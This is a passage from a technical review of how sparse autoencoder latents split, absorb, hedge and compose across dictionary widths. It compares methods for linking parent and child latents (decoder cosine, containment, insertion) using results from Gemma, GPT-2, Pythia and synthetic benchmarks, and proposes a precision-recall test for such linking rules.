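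Reporting the explained share for each latent would be more informative. A latent is probably composed if two or more meta-latents explain almost all of it, but looks more like a child if a single meta-latent explains only about half. The unexplained remainder still needs interpreting, and Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE uses only decoder weights and doesn't test activations or interventions. A researcher could also remove the composed latent's contribution from the activation vector, then remove those of its supposed parts, and compare how the language model's output changes.

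### Absorption

Two of the examples contain a component for a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains how such a component can end up in a latent for a specific word, and why the general latent for the letter then stops firing on that word.

Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular unit directions for a general concept, such as "starts with S", and a specific one, such as "short". The specific concept occurs only with the general one, so the activation vector on "short" is $w_1 + w_2$. Shi and colleagues present a series of dictionaries that all reconstruct this vector perfectly. In each dictionary, the general latent contributes $(1-\delta)w_1$ and the specific latent contributes $w_2 + \delta w_1$, where $\delta$ ranges from 0 to 1 across the series. Each latent represents its own concept at $\delta = 0$, but by $\delta = 1$ the general latent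 contributes nothing and the specific one contributes both directions.

Their calculation leaves the length of the decoder directions free. If every decoder direction has length one, the L1 penalty on this input is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Each step towards absorption lowers the penalty and costs nothing in reconstruction. The final saving is the same as for "blue square". The difference is that a blue thing need not be square, while "short" always starts with S.

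Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing on inputs with both features, a fifth of the inputs it should cover. The rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

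An encoder must be able to exclude these inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single ReLU latent can separate one set of activation vectors from another only if a flat boundary can pass between them. Nested concepts with separate directions easily meet this condition. For example, an encoder pointing along $w_1 - w_2$ gives 1 when only the general concept is present and 0 when both are.

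### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts that asked for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from the activation vector. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

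In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its cosine to the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

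Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter dropped. Shi and colleagues report that removing the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent absorbed the S direction, because the intervention isolates that direction.

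Decoder cosine would not reveal the link. If the two latents shared only the S direction, their cosine would be about 0.07, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.08 by chance.

To measure absorption more generally, Chanin and colleagues first separate it from ordinary splitting. They let a probe use one latent, then two, and so on, and count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. At layer 0, they find one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Both are easy to find and interpret, so this split does little harm. A latent for a single word doesn't count as part of a split because it improves detection of the whole letter too little to meet the threshold.

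They then collect words that the full probe classifies correctly but that activate no latent in the split. They count a word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect on spelling exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity to the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

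The absorption rate rises as SAEs get wider and sparser. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the average rate for an SAE reaches about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK training. In SAEBench, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every architecture except Matryoshka SAEs.

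Chanin and colleagues consider their measure conservative, since it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires, but more weakly. It could also count absorption where there is none. A cosine of 0.025 is barely more than one standard deviation above zero in 2,304 dimensions, so the measure relies mostly on the effect of removing the latent. Removing a latent for a whole word might harm spelling even if the latent hasn't absorbed a letter, because the model needs to know which word it is. The projection experiment rules this out for "short", but the general measure doesn't include that step. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of the measure's false-positive rate.

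### When splitting or absorption is optimal

Two theoretical papers from 2026 suggest that training could hardly avoid these effects. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. For two latents whose activations are sometimes zero, the condition is that $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their decoder directions, must lie within the range of

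$$\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1$$

on inputs where latent 1 is silent. Here $z_2$ is the second latent's activation and $\bar z_2$ is its mean.

Suppose latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is too, so the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a specific latent that fires only alongside it. Splitting avoids this by replacing the dog latent with one latent per breed, and absorption does so by turning the dog latent into one for dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting for this reason.

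Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 Small SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired wherever a certain grammatical latent did. Perfect containment within one dictionary may therefore result from testing on text unlike the SAE's training data.

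The condition is easier to meet than it sounds because it depends on the range of activations, not their frequency. A pair can pass if the labrador latent fires strongly just once while the dog latent is silent. So the theory doesn't rule out the pairs with 70% or 90% containment that other researchers use to build hierarchies. The theory covers idealised dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, without the limits of a real encoder. It doesn't directly cover TopK SAEs, where Peng and colleagues found that some parents return at large widths.

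Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, instead assume a fixed cost $\lambda$ for every active latent. They use the same family as the geometric model of a split, with children $p + a\,r_i$, and compare a dictionary containing only the parent with one containing only the children. When $k$ children are present together, the parent alone costs $\lambda$ for sparsity and leaves an error of $a^2k$. The children cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. The parent alone is cheaper when

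$$\lambda > \frac{a^2 k}{k-1}$$

If only one child is present at a time, the right-hand side is infinite, and using the children always gives a lower loss once the dictionary has room for them. Mutually exclusive families such as days of the week should therefore split readily. Families whose members often occur together should stay unsplit longer, especially if the members differ little. Keeping the parent and adding a latent for each child's specific part also gives perfect reconstruction, but its sparsity penalty is $\lambda(k+1)$, because it always needs one more active latent than using the children alone. This agrees with Dorrell's result.

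Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only outcome "absorption", which is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. The TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained crossed over close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 artificial settings. In Pythia-160m, they measured how much better SAE decoder directions matched a family's shared direction than its members' directions. In families held back for testing, this measure followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. They developed it after finding that family size dominated their preregistered measure, so the held-back families are the more reliable evidence.

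### Taking the parent from the narrow dictionary

Absorption lowers containment within a wide dictionary, and in Chanin and colleagues' artificial example containment falls to 0. Taking the parent's activations from the narrow dictionary avoids this. If the narrow SAE has no latent for the child, no latent can replace the parent on the child's inputs, so the parent has to fire on them.

In Bussmann and colleagues' small dictionaries, for example, the female-words latent fires on "Lily" in the 300-latent dictionary but not in the 1,000-latent one. Computing containment first with the narrow parent and then with its closest match in the wide dictionary would reveal this change. A large drop suggests absorption. If both figures are high, the child has appeared alongside an intact parent.

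Coverage provides a check in the other direction. In the artificial example, the wide general latent covers 80% of the inputs where the narrow parent would fire, and adding the child raises coverage to 100%. A novel latent would add almost nothing to this coverage.

The method fails if absorption has already occurred in the narrow dictionary. The "short" latent comes from the narrower of the two Gemma Scope widths that Chanin and colleagues examined. Comparing that dictionary with a wider one wouldn't link the "short" latent to the S latent, because the S latent already doesn't fire on "short" in the narrow dictionary. A researcher can try an even narrower dictionary, or replace the parent with a probe if the concept is known in advance.

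### Hedging in the narrow dictionary

A parent latent from a narrow dictionary may merge features that tend to occur together, because merging can reduce reconstruction error when the dictionary has too few latents for the features in the data. This is called *hedging*, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. For example, the latent for HTML link tags described in the section on stitching had taken on part of the stylesheet direction. Shi and colleagues attribute hedging to the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

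We can calculate how hedging affects the matching scores in a simple case. Suppose a narrow latent fires exactly when feature $p$ is present, and a second feature $s$, perpendicular to $p$, has no latent of its own. If $s$ is present on a fraction $c$ of the inputs that contain $p$, the decoder direction that minimises the error is $p + c\,s$. If a wide dictionary gives $s$ its own latent, the cosine between that latent and the narrow one is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. If $s$ never occurs without $p$, the narrow reconstruction lacks a share $1-c$ of the new latent's contribution.

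| $c$ | Cosine to the narrow latent | Share missing | Effect of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | error falls |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | no change |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.2 | error rises |

In the last row, insertion classifies the latent as redundant, even though the narrow SAE adds the same 80% of $s$ every time $p$ occurs, whether or not $s$ is present. Refitting the narrow decoder after the insertion would reveal the mistake, because the error falls to zero once the old latent's decoder direction can return to $p$. Refitting wouldn't help a composed latent whose parts the narrow SAE already reconstructs, so it distinguishes the two cases.

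Hedging can also look like splitting, because in both cases two wide latents replace one narrow latent. If $s$ sometimes occurs without $p$, containment can distinguish hedging from splitting. A child should fire almost entirely on inputs where its parent fires, while a merely correlated feature will also fire elsewhere. If $s$ always accompanies $p$, it behaves like a child, and calling it one may be reasonable.

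Shi and colleagues add that whether a merged latent is an error depends on what the SAE is meant to recover. The language model may itself merge correlated features. If so, the narrow SAE would describe the model correctly, even if a person would list the two features separately.

### Too few or too many active latents

The sparsity setting can also cause mixing, at any width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data with a known average number of features present. Their first experiment used five features, two of them present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but one that started from the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from it. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired some of its direction. When the correlation was negative,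 they acquired a negative amount of it.

With 50 features, of which an average of 11 were active at once, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary of the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so training favors the wrong directions when L0 is too low. An L0 of 5 affected all the latents, while an L0 of 18 mixed some but left many correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

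Such mixing could create false parents. If a latent's direction combines its own concept with a second, perpendicular concept at 44% of the first's weight, its cosine with a clean latent for the second reaches 0.4, the Gemma Scope threshold. Containment would show only that the concepts are correlated. Training with a second seed probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because the mixing comes from correlations in the data, which don't change with the seed. Retraining at a higher L0 is the better test, because it should weaken a link that comes from mixing.

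Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents in a dictionary to choose its L0. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0, and they report that on Gemma 2 2B the L0 chosen this way coincides with the best performance on probing tasks. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If so, high similarity between latents in one dictionary, which others have treated as a sign of splitting, may partly reflect a poor choice of sparsity.

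### Splits that add no concept

A dictionary can also split a concept that has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the data contained only two concepts. For penalty weights up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues also found one binary property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

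Under an L1 penalty, extra width can always encourage finer latents. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. Points can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder bias, and points close enough to the bias need no latent. So if finer latents keep appearing as width grows, that is not evidence that the language model makes finer distinctions.

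These artefacts score like child latents on most measures, because they fire on a subset of the old latent's inputs and each can improve reconstruction in its own small region. A better test is whether the same latents reappear when the SAE is trained with a different seed. The 1,000 latents in the cluster experiment were constructed randomly, and another random draw would give different latents that work equally well. The divisions in a trained SAE may be equally arbitrary.

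Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose changing the criterion instead. They judge a dictionary by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit its activations at a given reconstruction error. A rough upper limit per input is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the width and $B$ is the number of bits for each activation's strength. The logarithm is the cost of identifying which latents are active, so extra width is no longer free. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the limit is 1,405 bits with $B = 7$. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation vector takes 5,376 bits, and a dictionary with one latent for every possible input takes 13,993.

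They apply the idea to two on/off concepts, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The second always has a lower L0, but its description isn't always shorter. If A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, describing them takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three. The three latents give the shorter description once B is present on about a quarter of the inputs that contain A. Minimising description length therefore favours a separate latent for a combination only when the combination is common enough.

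However, the criterion doesn't reliably prevent composition. If every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, all equally likely, six separate latents take 5.5 bits and nine composed ones take 4.5. The simplest form of the criterion also favours absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, the general and specific latents take 1.10 bits when both fire normally, and 1.01 when the general one doesn't fire on the specific one's inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a tree-shaped code that uses bits for a specific latent only when the general one is active. With this code, the latents take 0.99 bits when both fire normally, which is less than either of the earlier figures.

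Dictionaries of different widths rarely have equal reconstruction error, so their description lengths can't be compared directly without retraining. When Ayonrinde and colleagues matched the error in SAEs for images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Description length can therefore help choose a width, but a short description doesn't prove that a language model uses the concept.

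### The cases compared

In the table below, M marks an entry that researchers have measured in at least one example, and I marks one inferred from the arithmetic or the training incentives. Unless otherwise noted, containment means containment in the candidate parent from the narrow dictionary. Researchers have measured insertion results for latents grouped by cosine, but not for latents whose true origin was known. The seed column is all inferred, because studies of seed stability haven't sorted latents by these causes.

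| Case | Best cosine | Similar narrow latents | Containment | Insertion into the narrow SAE | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of a split | high, or low if its specific part is strong (I) | usually one (I) | near 1 (I) | error falls only if the specific part is strong (I) | recurs if the distinction is real (I) |
| Novel latent | low, about 0.3 for "make sure" (M) | none (M) | near the base rate (I) | error falls for 96% of latents at or below 0.7 (M) | recurs (I) |
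| Composed, two parts | 0.71 (I) | two or more (M) | near 1 in each part (I) | error rises (I) | depends on which combinations the SAE learns (I) |
| Composed, three or more parts | $1/\sqrt{n}$, at most 0.58 (I) | none at 0.7 (I) | near 1 in each part (I) | error rises unless much of the content is new (I) | depends on which combinations the SAE learns (I) |
| Absorbing child | as for other children (I) | usually one (I) | high in the narrow parent, near 0 in its wide counterpart (M) | as for other children (I) | which inputs the parent loses may change (I) |
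| Feature freed from a hedged latent | rises with how often the features occur together (I) | one (I) | equals the overlap between the features (I) | error may rise until the decoder is refitted (I) | recurs (I) |
| Mixing from a low L0 | raised or lowered by correlated features (M, artificial data) | several weak ones (I) | reflects the correlation (I) | unclear | recurs, but changes with L0 (I) |
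| Split that adds no concept | often high (I) | one (I) | near 1 (I) | error may fall (I) | often fails to recur (I) |

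## Checking links against concepts whose hierarchy is known

Two similarity scores can give the same result for a link and both be wrong. For example, decoder cosine and insertion both classify a child as novel if its specific part is strong enough. Chanin (2026) similarly argues in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that benchmarks can give perfectly repeatable scores while measuring the wrong thing.

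Checking whether a link is correct requires knowing the hierarchy from a source other than the SAEs. One source is labelled text. For example, every word beginning with "ab" also begins with "a". But labels cover only a few concepts, and the language model may not represent them the way people do. The other source is synthetic data built from features the researcher chose. The researcher then knows the full hierarchy, but only for an artificial system.

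### Letters, cities and species

Peng and colleagues tested their dictionaries on three labelled hierarchies, keeping only categories with at least 100 examples:

| Domain | Texts | Categories | Parent–child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes | 216 |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries | 87 |
| Species | 382,781 names of 123,495 species | 499 groups, from kingdom down to genus | 453 |

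They split each dataset in half. On the first half, they tried every latent at every possible threshold and kept the combination that detected the category with the highest F1. They then measured its F1 on the second half, because a dictionary of 131,072 latents offers many chances to fit a category by accident.

At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. Wider dictionaries also contained more pairs in which different latents detected the parent and the child, each with an F1 above 0.6.

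The scores for parents are the most informative part of this result. If latents only became more specific with width, the best detectors for first letters, continents and kingdoms should have got worse, and they did not. Better detection of narrow categories in wide dictionaries is less informative, because almost any account of splitting predicts it.

However, a pair counts as recovered in this test if the dictionary has a good detector for each category, whether or not any matching method would link the two. In the geography data, a latent for Europe and a latent for France could both score well without ever firing on the same text, because Peng and colleagues embedded the question "what country is [city] in" to test countries and "what continent is [city] in" to test continents. They included the questions because no width detected continents reliably without them.

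Zhang and colleagues ran a second labelled test in *HiPACE*, using noun families (such as fruit, with members apple, banana and pear) from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The held-out test covered 75 families at layer 6 of Pythia-160m and 41 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings, which replaced the true members with words from other families, fitted the predicted ordering as closely as the true families did. This is good evidence that the dictionaries reflect real families, but it doesn't identify individual parents. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made the parent category a more likely output, and adding a child direction had the same median effect at layer 6.

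### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues designed their test around a theory of why wide dictionaries should contain both parents and children. They assume that a language model represents each text as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

They call these *atomic features*, or atoms. Atom $i$ has direction $a_i$ and strength $z_i(x)$, and no text uses more than $K$ atoms. The main result, which they call the recovery principle, says which atoms a dictionary of width $m$ will find when $m$ is smaller than $M$. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

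$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the condition admits rarer atoms and keeps all those it admitted before. Narrow dictionaries should therefore contain the most common atoms, and wider ones should contain the same atoms and more.

The guarantee is numerically weak. If an atom's prevalence falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the width. Going from 512 latents to 131,072 makes the dictionary 256 times as wide, but the guaranteed set only 16 times as large. The theory also leaves $C$ unspecified, so the number of guaranteed atoms can't be calculated for any actual dictionary. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees.

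The proof requires several conditions:

- Every text uses exactly $K$ atoms, and the SAE may use the same number of latents.
- Each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom.
- The strengths of the atoms on a text vary over a full range of combinations.
- Training brings the reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible.

Hierarchies violate the second condition, because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A wide enough dictionary then has three latents for the family, one that fires with the parent and one for each child.

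This second theorem covers only when the latents fire, because the data don't determine their directions. For a parent $p$ and child $c$ with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$, and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

Both sides give the same reconstruction with the same latents active on the same inputs. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the child latent on the right has a cosine of $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ with the parent, which is zero or negative. A rule that links latents by high decoder cosine would therefore miss every child in the dictionaries where, according to the theory, both parent and child exist.

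A negative $\lambda$ would give absorption, with part of the parent's contribution moving into the child. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, because a negative $\lambda$ would then require the parent latent's activation to fall below zero on some inputs. If a real model always represents "starts with S" at least as strongly as "short", this argument doesn't apply and absorption remains possible.

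### How a parent can vanish and return

The theory has to explain why researchers have so often seen general latents disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues' answer is that narrow dictionaries contain *molecules*, which are latents whose directions mix several atoms. They illustrate this with a family consisting of a pet atom, a cat atom and a dog atom:

| Latents available | Directions learned | Latent that fires on both cats and dogs |
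|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | the only one |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | none |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | pet |

The general latent appears when the autoencoder has one latent or three, but not when it has two. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting because it happens at intermediate widths.

The last step depends on how the strengths vary. If pet and cat are always present at equal strength, the "pet + cat" latent reconstructs every cat text perfectly, so a separate pet latent would not improve reconstruction and would require a second active latent. If the two strengths instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a single "pet + cat" latent leaves an eighth of the family's energy unexplained. Separate latents remove this error, but the SAE can use both only if $k$ allows an extra active latent.

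Peng and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the first-letter test. In the Gemini dictionaries, F1 for words beginning with "a" fell as width increased from 512, then rose at larger widths. F1 for some other letters changed in the same way.

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues repeated the test with $k$ fixed at 128, using their retrained narrow dictionaries. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. The result also makes the parent's return harder to attribute to width, because the widest dictionaries in the original series had both more latents and a looser limit on how many could be active. The control doesn't include a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the width at which Peng and colleagues give detailed figures for the dip. Retraining that dictionary at $k = 128$ would be the most direct test.

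### The letter "a" in detail

Peng and colleagues' figures for "a" make it possible to check several matching methods against a known answer. They took the best detector for each "a" prefix in the widest dictionary and used these directions as stand-ins for atoms. They then wrote latents from narrower dictionaries as sums of these directions. The best "a" detector at width 512 is approximately

$$0.91\,u_{\text{a}} + 0.11\,u_{\text{as}} + 0.08\,u_{\text{ab}} + 0.03\,u_{\text{ap}} + 0.02\,u_{\text{ah}}$$

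and the best one at width 2,048 is approximately $0.92\,u_{\text{a}} + 0.10\,u_{\text{ah}}$.

We can estimate the cosine between them by assuming that all directions have length one and that the stand-in atoms are perpendicular. Training enforces the first assumption. The second is roughly true, since the median cosine between the "a"-prefix detectors in the widest dictionary is 0.008, though some pairs are further from perpendicular. The estimate is

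$$0.91 \times 0.92 + 0.02 \times 0.10 \approx 0.84$$

The published sums omit about 15% of each latent's squared length. The true cosine could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on how the missing parts align, so the pair almost certainly passes a threshold of 0.7.

Judged by direction, then, the "a" latent persists from 512 to 2,048. Its recall, the share of words in each group that it detects, tells a different story:

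| Width | "ah" (70 words) | "ab" (339) | "ap" (292) | "as" (456) | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A researcher who followed this latent by cosine alone would miss that it lost almost two thirds of its coverage. Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in simulations, where setting $k$ too small reduced persistence by activation more than persistence by direction.

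The missing words activate new latents at width 2,048. The "ab" latent is approximately $0.85\,u_{\text{ab}} + 0.36\,u_{\text{a}}$, so its cosine to the old "a" latent is about

$$0.36 \times 0.91 + 0.85 \times 0.08 \approx 0.40$$

The true value lies between about 0.25 and 0.55, allowing for the omitted parts, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects a link that is correct by spelling rules. In the geometric model of a split, this child's specific part is about 2.4 times as strong as the part it shares with its parent.

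Insertion would probably label the "ab" latent novel too, unless other narrow latents supply much of its direction.

Containment does better. The recall figures don't show exactly which words activate both latents, but they set limits on the overlap. The "ab" latent fires on 87.3% of "ab" words and the old "a" latent on 96.2%, so at least 83.5% activate both. Dividing by 87.3% gives a containment of at least 0.96. The same calculation works for the other children, and for the "a" latent at width 2,048:

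| New latent at 2,048 | Cosine to "a" at 512 | Containment in "a" at 512 | Containment in "a" at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" | 0.40 | at least 0.96 | at most 0.27 |
| "ap" | 0.33 | at least 0.86 | at most 0.38 |
| "as" | 0.41 | at least 0.99 | at most 0.50 |

Containment in the narrow parent finds all three children at a cut-off of 0.7, while decoder cosine finds none. Taking the parent from the same dictionary as the children also finds none. These results apply only to words with the relevant prefix, at the thresholds Peng and colleagues chose for each detector.

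Even the weak directional link is gone in the widest dictionary, where the old "a" latent has a cosine of 0.91 to the "a" direction but only about 0.08 to the "ab" direction.

Prefixes are a simple case because every successor of the "a" latent belongs to one hierarchy. Peng and colleagues also decomposed a latent at width 4,096 that fires on mentions of "transform". Its largest components in the widest dictionary represent transformation in general, the Transformers films and toys, change, electrical transformers, and geometric transformations such as rotations. An electrical transformer is not a kind of transformation in any useful sense, so calling its latent a child of the "transform" latent would treat two concepts as related because they share a word. Labelled hierarchies contain no examples like this, so a linking rule that does well on them could still fail on such latents.

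### Whether any width gives canonical units

Leask and colleagues doubt that any width gives a canonical set of units, and advise researchers to choose a width that suits their task. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect mixtures to separate into atoms as dictionaries grow if $k$ is suitable.

Much of the evidence fits both views. The recovery principle predicts that narrow dictionaries will lack rare features, which Leask and colleagues cite as evidence of incompleteness. It also allows latents to be mixtures, which they cite as evidence against treating latents as indivisible. The two sides disagree about whether these faults would remain in a wide enough dictionary with the right sparsity.

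Their experiments can't settle this because Peng and colleagues studied text embeddings and raised $k$ with width, while Leask and colleagues studied residual streams, with L0 roughly level across the GPT-2 series. Peng and colleagues suggest that the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet learned mixtures because their sparsity penalty was too high, and the same could be true of the GPT-2 series. A residual-stream series in which L0 rises with width would test that explanation.

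Even the widest Gemini dictionary falls short of being canonical. Its best "ab" detector misses a quarter of "ab" words, and one latent is the best detector for both "ac" and "ak". Peng and colleagues describe its directions as proxies for atoms and don't claim to have verified them. The labelled tests support the narrower conclusion that a wide dictionary can have good detectors for both a general concept and its subdivisions.

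### Synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the largest benchmark with a built-in hierarchy, generates 768-dimensional activation vectors from 16,384 features, about 34 of which are present at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, at most one of which can be present at a time, and only when the parent is present. Other settings make some features much more common than others and introduce correlations between them.

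They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents and compared the latents with the true features. None of the SAEs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best, despite relatively poor reconstruction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a wider gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in tests with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings.

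In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested nesting directly, following a protocol from a published list of open problems about superposition. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 possible parent–child pairs. Plascencia varied the L1 penalty, the width, and the share of pairs in which the child could occur only with its parent, and trained 20 SAEs at each of ten settings.

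None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a parent with its child. Most latents weren't close to any true feature, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. At the one setting with 512 latents, an average of 3.6% of the features, or about nine of the 256, had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the feature. An average input contained about six true features but activated about 120 latents. Doubling the length of training at another setting made almost no difference. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser across the full range of settings, gave nearly the same results.

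Plascencia counts a feature as split when two latents both have a cosine of at least 0.95 to it. By this definition, Plascencia detected splitting in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents and in none of the 180 with 256. These counts don't measure how often parents split into children, because two such latents point in nearly the same direction.

The low recovery is the more important finding for matching, because a link between two latents can't be right or wrong about the features' hierarchy if the latents don't correspond to true features. The low recovery may be specific to difficult conditions, since Plascencia used plain ReLU SAEs with no method for reviving inactive latents. Peng and colleagues also simulated data with eight features present at a time, but they used 512 dimensions instead of 64 and trained TopK SAEs. When $k$ was set to the true number of features present, 92% to 99% of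 latents on hierarchical data persisted by activation, depending on the width. A test of linking methods should therefore begin by checking how many features the SAEs recovered.

### Measuring the precision and recall of links

None of these studies reports the precision or recall of parent–child links between dictionaries of different widths, and no such figures appear to have been published elsewhere. SynthSAEBench scores reconstruction, feature recovery, classification and sparsity, all of which concern single latents or whole dictionaries.

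Its trees could supply the missing measurement. Together they contain 10,752 direct parent–child pairs. A dictionary of 2,688 latents would have room for every feature that has children, and one of 10,880 would have room for every feature in the trees. The test could run as follows:

1. Train both dictionaries with several seeds, choosing L0 values close to the true number of active features.
2. Assign a latent to a true feature only if it fires on nearly the same inputs. Peng and colleagues require an F1 of at least 0.8 in their simulations, checked on separate data.
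3. List the true links, meaning every narrow latent assigned to a parent and every wide latent assigned to one of its children.
4. Apply the linking rule without using these assignments, then compare its links with the list.

Precision is the share of the rule's links that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the rule finds. If the list had 1,000 links and a rule made 600, of which 450 were correct, its precision would be 75% and its recall 45%. Overall accuracy would be useless here because the two dictionaries form about 29 million pairs, and fewer than 0.04% of them could be true direct links. A rule that never linked anything would therefore be more than 99.9% accurate.

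Links that involve unassigned latents should be counted separately. So should links that skip a generation, because linking a grandparent to a grandchild is a smaller mistake than linking two different trees.

Chanin's audit of benchmarks suggests two useful controls. One is a perfect SAE, whose directions and activations are copied from the true features. Any errors on perfect SAEs come from the matching rule, not from training. The other is an SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among its latents. Shuffling should reduce cosine links to chance but leave containment links unchanged. These controls are worth running because plausible scores can fail badly. In the audit, two established benchmark scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

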